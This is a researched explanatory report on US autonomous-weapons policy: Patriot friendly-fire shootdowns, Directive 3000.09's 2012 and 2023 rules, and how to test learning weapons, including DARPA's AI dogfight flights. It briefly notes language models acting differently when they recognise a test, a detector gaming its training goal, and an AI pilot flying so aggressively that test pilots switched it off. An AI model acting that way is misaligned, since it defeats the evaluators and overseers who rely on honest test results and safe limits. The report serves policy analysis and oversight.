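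Scharre regards the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The Tornado case fits that description well, because a hidden transponder fault, missing codes, absent radios, broad software criteria and a routine descent combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* are more hopeful. These organizations, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that people in them stay wary and catch small errors before they grow. On this view, experienced crews whose commanders encouraged doubt could have operated the same Patriot much more safely. Hawley judged that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

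In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that both schools start too late, after the military has put the system into use. He puts much of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements first, then contractors design and build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hazards that nobody discovers because developers don't know how soldiers will use the system, and known hazards that nobody repairs.

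His clearest example is a Patriot failure in the 1991 war. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran, and a battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they had not hurried to deliver it because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

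The three theories overlap, but each predicts something that the others do not.

| Theory | What goes wrong | Evidence that would favor it over the others | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts of the system interact in ways nobody foresaw | Surprising failures despite skilled crews and careful design | Simpler or slower systems, or none |
| High-reliability organizations | Crews and commanders let small errors grow | Few accidents where better-run units use the same equipment | Experience, training and a habit of doubt |
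| Software development | Buyers and contractors settle the design without operators | Known flaws that more training could not have overcome | Early and repeated feedback from operators |

Ding tested the theories on four cases: the Patriot shootdowns, two naval accidents and one success. He used *process tracing*, which means reconstructing how one decision led to another and checking the sequence against each theory's predictions. His sources were declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with contractors and officials.

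In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after the crew reported that the plane was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems, had pressed for a display of how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare readings and do the arithmetic during combat.

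In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls let crew members at different stations take over the steering, which caused confusion about who had control. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists about the system.

The success came from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with its users. Its program planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

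Ding's best evidence about the Patriot is that people knew of its flaws beforehand, which suggests the shootdowns were foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Operational testers had also found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the flaw nor taught crews about it.

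The same evidence also supports the high-reliability school, because an organization that learned from its tests would at least have warned its crews. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, given how little time and information the crews had. The British inquiry counted training among the causes and thought that even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But waiting would have been risky for a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them, and it would have seemed reasonable only if they knew specifically about the flaw.

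Ding describes the waterfall process as typical of military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that had no such accidents. Without a comparison to those systems, his cases show how the process can lead to disaster but not how much it raises the odds. The successful program planned flights for 17 days and fired no weapons, and Ding warns that the benefits appeared in only one mission. Hawley combined several explanations, calling the shootdowns normal accidents, criticizing the Patriot units, and blaming the waterfall process.

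### A person as the safeguard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for the same problem in a wider range of air defense systems. They cataloged the automated functions of 28 and studied four that had destroyed the wrong aircraft: the Patriot, the Vincennes's Aegis system, the Russian-made Buk that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Russian-made Tor that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. The last two shootdowns killed 474 people. The Buk launcher was apparently working without its usual radar and command vehicles. The Iranian crew expected a cruise missile attack, could not reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide.

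Those crews, like the one that shot down the Tornado, were on alert with few sources of information beyond their own equipment. It is less clear how far automation was to blame, since nobody has established which mode either system was in. But on the Vincennes, the computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, and the crew got it wrong. Telling operators to distrust their machines would therefore prevent some shootdowns and cause others.

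Bode and Watts propose a more precise standard, which requires operators to understand how the system picks targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and to be able to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had never learned to recognize false alarms and could not see the wider air picture. In Hawley's account of the second shootdown, the tactical director did not understand what his order would do. A supervisor in that position provides little protection, whatever mode the system is in.

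The authors conclude that human control of air defenses has in some situations become "meaningless". The Patriot evidence supports that for the two shootdowns. But the authors chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases, like CNA's records of mistaken attacks, cannot show how often supervision works.

Two incidents are also too few to measure how often such shootdowns happen. If they happened independently and at a constant rate, two would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in a war like that one. The cases cannot show that requiring a person to approve every shot would have been safer, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did approve its shot.

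More accidents have happened since. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024 and Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. Counting such losses will not show how often crews catch a machine's mistakes. Operational tests could if testers staged situations the crews did not expect and recorded the results.

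## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require, and what changed in 2023?

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test weapons like the Patriot under realistic conditions, and to design them so that people can use judgment about what the weapons attack. It is an internal policy that the deputy secretary of defense signs, and the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel such policies every ten years. The Pentagon therefore replaced the 2012 text in January 2023. The White House ordered another update in 2026.

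The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design and testing to use in combat. Several things fall outside it:

- cyber capabilities
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand
- unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance drones
- autonomous systems that are not weapons

These exclusions do not depend on how dangerous something is. The directive has never applied to land mines, which go off without anyone choosing the victim. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that cyber capabilities stayed outside the directive in 2023 because other policies already governed them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), it is also unclear how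 the categories apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. These agents do not fire weapons, but they can influence what other weapons hit.

### No ban, and no required human in the loop

The directive requires every covered weapon to allow its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out in 2022 that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, has complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive also does not ban any weapon, although a number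 of news reports have claimed that US policy does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The service, which advises Congress, understands "human judgment" as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Those decisions can come before launch. Suppose a commander knows how a munition recognizes tanks, checks that no civilians are using a certain road, and sends the munition to search that road for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves the particular tank the munition hits.

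Whether that much judgment is enough depends on the case. In 2018 the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The reviewing officials decide for weapons that go through the senior review, and the military service or agency developing the weapon decides for the rest.

More specific rules support this general one. Testers must check that a weapon works against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The 2023 text adds that the controls should, for example, clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. If Hawley's account of the second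 Patriot shootdown is right, clearer controls might have prevented it.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need two approvals from top officials. Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, from attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as missiles or aircraft, and not people.
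- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships, again only against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

Before 2023, the Pentagon's purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line CNAS commentary on the new text, compared the remedy to a box that program staff now have to check. They must record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A new working group advises them if they are unsure, but makes no decisions itself. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, purchasing, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff.

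If a weapon does need the review, three officials must approve it at each stage. They check different things each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
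| Human judgment | The design allows it in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the system, tactics and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks | No separate check |
| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and plan of use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
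| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behavior |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| Use of AI | Plans follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Use will follow the same principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

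None of these checks includes a number. The standard for testing depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do more damage needs stronger evidence. This agrees with Scharre's idea of damage potential. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre hoped would help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

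The review begins with formal development, which leaves room for experiments in the early research phase. Horowitz emphasized in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that the directive does not cover that phase. At the time, the most advanced autonomous programs were still in it, including the Air Force's robotic wingmen and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships. But a program cannot avoid the review by calling its weapon experimental once it makes that weapon available for operational use, because the 2023 text defines this as fielding, even for prototypes.

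The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Scharre called this an "escape clause" from the approval process. The waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. Developers would therefore still have to test a weapon before it reached troops, but no senior official outside the program would have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

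### Five weapons under both texts

Under both versions of the directive, a missile that an operator fires at a particular enemy ship is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, even if it turns on its own seeker near the target, because a person chose the ship. This classification depends on tactics as well as engineering, since the operator has to fire in a way that makes it as likely as possible that only the chosen ship is in view when the seeker turns on. In crowded waters, the same missile might detect five ships, and its software would then have to choose among them.

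A crewed warship's missile defense is a supervised autonomous weapon when, in automatic mode, it selects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. Such a defense was exempt from senior review in 2012 and still is, as is a Patriot battery that protects a base with people in it. Scharre noted that the 2023 text requires a review of weapons that have an autonomous mode, and gave the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as examples. But the exemption still covers them if operators use that mode only in the permitted way. The Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft, therefore needs no senior review for its main use, although the rules on testing, controls and training still apply to it.

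The same defense on an uncrewed ship, however, needed both approvals in 2012, because the exemption applied only to places and vehicles with people in them. In 2023 it needs neither. Scharre also noticed that the new exemption only requires the weapon to be "defending" the uncrewed ship, while a weapon on a crewed ship must be for intercepting sudden or massed attacks.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought that word was "doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, wanders near enemy tanks and opens fire on them. The rules would allow this because tanks count as equipment, even though they usually have people inside. The exemption for crewed ships allows some risk to save the crew, so it is hard to see why a weapon that protects only a machine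 should face fewer conditions.

Under the 2023 directive, a munition that searches an area for any tank of one particular model counts as autonomous. The 2012 text allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator had selected but did not define them, so someone might have argued that all tanks of one model were such a group. The 2023 text rules this out because it counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a type of tank. Scharre considered this the most important clarification in the new text because it affects which weapons count as autonomous. The munition is for attack rather than defense, so no exemption applies, and it needs both approvals even if an operator can call it back.

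Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to hide before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. If the drones cannot distinguish those tanks from others of the same model nearby, they are in effect searching for a type of tank, and the brigade would be using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one.

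The 2023 text requires a new review of an approved weapon, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, intended targets, missions, operating locations or probable countermeasures change substantially. For example, a munition approved to attack air defense radars would need a new review if engineers retrained its software to attack missile launchers as well. The 2012 text required new tests after any change but did not list changes that require a new review.

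If the engineers only retrain the munition on better images of the same radars, it probably keeps its approval, though testers must still check that the update has not weakened its safety features. The directive does not define "substantially". The working group can advise on borderline cases only when asked.

### Which rules became tighter

Most of the rules that the Pentagon tightened in 2023 concern how it tests and monitors weapons, while most of those it loosened concern which weapons its top officials must review. The table compares the 2023 text with the 2012 text.

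| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing and training | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions | Tighter |
| After fielding | New tests when the weapon changes | Also monitoring for changes in its surroundings | Tighter |
| How the Pentagon buys the weapon | Not mentioned in the testing rules | The same testing rules for every route | Tighter |
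| "Minimizing" failures | Not defined | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives | Looser |
| Supervised defenses | Only for places and vehicles with people | Also for uncrewed vehicles, and from a distance | Looser |
| Who may ask for a waiver | Three officials | Any one of four officials | Looser |

The softer wording about confidence lowers the formal standard, but it is more honest. Scharre had argued in 2016 that testing cannot rule out failures, so nobody could keep a promise to "ensure" good performance. The weakness of the new wording is that someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

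"Acceptable levels" raises a similar problem. The 2023 text explains that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets", which is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires makes no mistakes but is useless. But officials could easily accept a failure rate that sounds low, such as Scharre's 1 in 10,000, even though it would mean many mistakes in a large war. The acceptable level should therefore refer to the number of mistakes in a whole campaign, but the directive does not specify what it refers to.

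Scharre concluded from the limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A drone that patrols for 24 hours and attacks whatever radars it finds must now have a geographic boundary. But the directive sets no maximum area, and a commander could intend a very large one.

Monitoring after fielding addresses brittleness, because a weapon that passed its tests in a desert may fail in a city even though nobody has changed it. Scharre welcomed the monitoring and the rule that applies the testing requirements to every method of buying a weapon. Without that rule, a program could have avoided the tests by using a purchasing route that normally involves little oversight from the secretary's office.

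The 2023 change to the rules for supervised defenses applies to more than uncrewed ships. The old text required the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned, but the new text lets a remote operator supervise it over a network while it protects a base. Breaking Defense read this to mean that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and the operator can't see anything. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires by mistake, as Patriots did in 2003. The directive does not explain how an operator could stop such a weapon once the link is lost.

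The 2023 text also drops a rule for uncrewed vehicles that carry semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 text required a design that prevented them from picking new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The definitions partly make up for this, because a weapon meant to pick new targets after losing contact is autonomous and needs the review. Poor communications also remain on the list of failures that designers must minimize. But the old rule specified exactly what designers had to prevent, in the situation where Scharre had most wanted them to decide the weapon's behavior beforehand.

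The waiver became easier to request. The 2012 text named three officials joined by "and", and the 2023 text named four joined by "or". Scharre took this to mean that, in theory, any of them can go to the deputy secretary, who still decides, without the others' agreement. The 2012 text also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review, and the 2023 text dropped this exception. The practical loss is probably small, because the directive separately requires the military services to have lawyers review every covered weapon, and the waiver clause does not mention that duty. But a waiver can now remove the senior officials' check that the lawyers have finished.

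### Human Rights Watch and the replies

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published a critique in 2023 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It approved of some changes, including the limit on area and the link to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. It also acknowledged that the rule on modified weapons could address an old complaint that the military armed surveillance drones without proper review. Its main objection was that the directive prohibits nothing. Officials may approve any autonomous weapon, and in an emergency the deputy secretary can waive their approval.

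The group wants national laws and a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. States would regulate other autonomous weapons. By the group's count, more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary. The directive, by contrast, permits autonomous weapons that target people if they have senior approval or a waiver. It distinguishes people from equipment mainly by relaxing the rules for weapons that attack equipment.

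Human Rights Watch also criticized the policy's narrow scope. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to police and border forces. It permits sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have sole control over the weapons. It still does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The group also raised a concern it credited to Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, that the more detailed review might speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

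Human Rights Watch's remaining complaints were about wording. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. The group feared that the Pentagon would now ignore harm to civilians from attacks on other targets. It also objected that the new text had dropped several references to "control".

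A Pentagon official answered some of this at a briefing for campaigners, saying that the new definition was meant to be broader and that the drafters had removed "control" because readers were confused about how it differed from "judgment". The full definition weakens the group's argument about unintended engagements, because both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things near the target beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The complaint about "control" is stronger. The old text referred to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties, while the new one refers to their interfering with its operation, which seems less serious.

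In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) replied more broadly that critics misunderstood the directive. It sets out when a weapon needs an extra review, and neither prohibits nor permits any particular kind. Human Rights Watch had described the 2012 text as "the world's first moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, apparently because it would expire after ten years, as all Pentagon directives do. Some Pentagon leaders also mistakenly treated the review as a barrier to developing such weapons. Kahn doubted that outright bans would work, because they tend to miss the most common military uses of autonomy and leave loopholes.

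Horowitz told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Scharre said the revision put in place the mechanics to carry out the reviews.

The two sides hardly disagree about what the directive does. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign in its early years, said that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". They disagree about whether the United States also needs a policy of self-restraint. Kahn's reply defends the directive well against the charge that it fails as arms control, but it does not answer the objections to the process itself, such as the easier waiver, the loose exemption for uncrewed vehicles and the secrecy about reviews. Those objections matter even to someone who thinks a ban would be a mistake.

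### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. In 2022, Horowitz confirmed that nobody had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

After the revision, officials stopped answering questions about reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, over months of inquiries, a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon or add anything about systems that had gone through the review or were going through it. One senior official said slightly more at a conference in August 2023. "We have started that process," the official said, adding that the details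 were classified and that the Pentagon was putting the new text's rigor into practice. This is the best public evidence that any review has begun, but it comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the weapon or say how the review ended.

The long record of no reviews has several possible explanations. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The weapons may also have still been in the research phase that Horowitz described, when they do not need approval yet. Or developers may have deliberately kept their weapons below the threshold for review. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can find and follow targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final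 decision on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

The directive had an effect even without any reviews if the threshold encouraged developers to keep a person in the decision, but it had much less if programs received waivers or were not ready. Any of these explanations fits the empty record, so the record is not evidence of whether reviewers would recognize a dangerous weapon.

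Congress has since required the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029, under the fiscal 2025 defense act (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*). Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved or refused, those still under review, and those that received a waiver. The first was due by December 31, 2025, and had to cover all relevant earlier years. The fiscal 2026 act (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*) requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The reports and notifications may have classified annexes.

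In March 2026, nearly three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security wrote that it knew of no reports that the US military had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offense, and of no Pentagon statement denying it. The public does not know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, though members of the defense committees may know by now.

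## How can a weapon that learns from data be tested?

The senior review depends on test results, and reliable results are hard to get for a weapon whose behavior comes from training data. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

Testers have never been able to try every condition, so they try a sample and assume that the weapon behaves similarly in between. If a shell lands close to its target at 10 kilometers and at 20, it will almost certainly do so at 15. Engineers know beforehand where physics makes behavior change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes will be. A network that recognizes a truck in two photographs may miss it in a third that looks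 much the same to a person. Such errors can occur under ordinary conditions, and testers may fail to reproduce them because they cannot recreate the exact image. Standard statistical test plans therefore make these systems look more predictable than they are.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average from a well-chosen sample, but they have to search for the worst case, using each result to choose the next test. Software can automate the search, but existing tools need an approved simulation. For some neural networks, engineers can also prove mathematically that errors stay below a certain size.

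CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, makes eight recommendations, four about how the Pentagon develops AI and autonomous systems and four about how it tests them. Several aim to find problems early, when engineers can fix them cheaply. The recommendations do not settle how many tests are enough, a question that elementary statistics can partly answer.

### How many trials it takes

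Suppose the Pentagon wants evidence that a weapon makes a wrong engagement in fewer than 1 of every 100 attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the weapon would have a 99 percent chance of completing one trial without a mistake, and a probability of 0.99ⁿ of completing *n* independent trials without one. That probability first falls below 5 percent at 299 trials, so 299 trials without a mistake would support a rate under 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence.

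In general, testers need the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate they want to rule out. For small rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| Failure rate that testers want to rule out | Independent trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The last row is the rate that Scharre imagined for a weapon that would still have attacked friendly forces 200 times in Iraq.

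If testers see one failure, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the claim that the weapon fails less than 1 time in 100. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

These are large numbers for live testing. The 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft and weapons at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the Air Force tests AI. Even with five trials on each flight, 2,995 trials would take about 600 flights, nearly a third of the wing's annual missions, to test one version of one weapon. Munitions are even harder to test, because each full live trial uses one up.

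### Trials that resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which troops will use the weapon. Suppose a weapon makes 1 mistake in 1,000 attacks in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog. If testers run 299 trials at a desert range that never has fog, the weapon has a 74 percent chance of passing them all. But if a fifth of the attacks in the next war take place in fog, the weapon will make about 2 mistakes per 100 attacks, twice the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

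The trials must also be independent. Flying a drone past the same parked tank 299 times in one afternoon tests it in only one situation. Random trials also provide little evidence of how the weapon will perform against an enemy who tries to make it fail, which is another reason to search for the worst case separately. Some language models are harder to test because they can behave differently when they recognize a test.

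Training data can have the same gaps, and test images taken from the same collection will not reveal them. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers therefore examine the data as well as the system. They verify that the data are correct, properly labeled, sufficient and free of tampering. They also validate the data by checking that they cover the whole mission in realistic proportions. The guidebook recommends "data cards", short documents in which developers record the data's origin, when and why they were collected, any changes the developers made, and known limitations. A tester who reads that the collection contains little fog can start by testing the system in fog.

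Developers can also train a system for the wrong goal. The guidebook's example is a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, training will push the detector to raise an alarm whenever there is any doubt, until false alarms make it useless despite an excellent score. Wallin recommends that program offices, testers and operators keep discussing what to measure, since a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field.

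Wallin wants the same done for the Pentagon's ethical principles. Testers cannot measure "equitability" directly, but they could compare how often a system misidentifies people from different groups, provided someone has decided how large a difference is acceptable. He asks the Pentagon's policy offices to work this out with engineers and to share case studies, so that testers build up experience like they already have with crewed aircraft.

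### What an update does to old evidence

The 299 trials are evidence about one version of the software. Unlike editing one line of a program, retraining a network can change its behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. The old trials still provide some evidence about the new version if it behaves much like the old one, but nobody can tell how much without testing the new version.

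Small risks also add up. If each weekly update had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year would be 41 percent.

Testers deal with updates through *regression testing*, which means repeating earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything. The directive requires regression testing for changed weapons, and the guidebook adds that for systems that keep learning in use, these tests must cover worst-case as well as average performance. Suppose, however, that testers find 12 failures, engineers add those 12 cases to the training data, and the system then handles all 12. The engineers have fixed those cases, but testers still know very little about the failure rate on other cases. To estimate that rate, they need new cases that the developers have not seen.

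Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the military will have to accept very frequent AI updates. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, which covers a CNAS event for Wallin's report, he recalled that the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in blocks every couple of years. That left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a gradual introduction, whereas AI updates may come within hours or days. He thinks these updates are necessary because AI that nobody updates during a war becomes outdated and the enemy learns to corrupt it, until it is worse than having no AI.

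Shanahan suggested putting testers in combat units, perhaps wearing a patch like the one for graduates of the Air Force's weapons school, to show that they are qualified to test AI. Updates would then not always have to go back to a central test facility. He offered this as an idea to think through and did not work out the details.

Such testers could probably run too few trials between updates to catch rare faults. A unit that managed 30 well-run trials with no failures could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 but nothing much lower. That is enough to catch an update that has gone badly wrong, and the unit would know the local terrain, weather and enemy better than testers in a distant laboratory. A workable arrangement might be for a central team to run the large automated tests while the unit checks whether the update works in local conditions. The testers would also need the authority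 to refuse an update their commander wants, and the Pentagon would have to find these testers while it is cutting its testing staff.

### The AI that won in simulation

Simulation can supply enough trials, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which matches the real failure rate only if the simulator is accurate. Shield AI, a company that builds autonomous pilots, runs millions of simulated dogfights a day to train its software, according to its *Autonomy for the World*. At that speed, 2,995 trials take less than five minutes.

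The best-known test of this is the Air Combat Evolution program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began in 2019. It aimed to build AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight, a battle between aircraft within sight of each other. In August 2020 eight teams entered AI pilots in a simulated tournament. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The program manager praised the AI but noted that it had won in a "limited environment".

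In December 2022 the program moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can run experimental flight software. DARPA skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Four teams flew their software against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board to take over if needed. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the program manager considered normal.

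In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team began with defensive maneuvers and built up to head-on passes, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to software that controlled the flight. Officials would not say who won, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told an audience in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's tests, but it is not clear whether he meant simulated or real flights.

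Wallin said at the CNAS event that the program ran into trouble quickly once the AI was in a real aircraft. He said test pilots shut the AI off and ended the test because of the new behaviors that had excited people in simulation. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, says that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

Both accounts can be true if the pilots switched the AI off on earlier flights, before the dogfights of September 2023. Wallin's wording suggests this, since he was describing the start of the live tests. Shield AI's engineers partly support him, writing that pilots on early test flights found the AI too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. But DARPA's report of no major problems covers those first flights. Nobody has published a count of how often pilots took over, so the evidence for Wallin's version is his own remark and Shield AI's recollection.

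The story still makes sense. In a simulator without safety limits, an AI pilot loses nothing by flying very close to its opponent if that wins the fight. Air Force pilots train under safety rules that forbid some of the quickest ways to win, and Shield AI's live flights stopped if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

Testers also need to decide before the flight how to score a trial that the pilot ends, or they will be tempted to score it in whichever way suits the program. If the maneuver was dangerous, the AI failed. If it was safe but strange, the maneuver may have been correct and the pilot's distrust may have been the problem, but a weapon that its operators keep switching off is of little use either way.

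Wallin concludes that the Pentagon should place operators with developers near the start of a program, well before operational testing. The X-62A team did something similar after each flight. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied the aircraft's closing speed to its distance from the opponent, and Shield AI's engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately. Hawley wanted the same for the Patriot, and Ding's best example of military software came from a team that worked this way with its users.

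Wallin recommends that the Pentagon give contractors and testers a common set of validated simulation tools, including shared models of the environment, friendly forces and the enemy. At present, programs often build their own. To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the result of a real flight, make the flight, and then trust the simulator only where its prediction matches the result. Common tools would let programs share that work and let testers compare systems fairly. But if the shared model of an enemy radar is wrong, every system that passes the simulated test may fail against the real radar.

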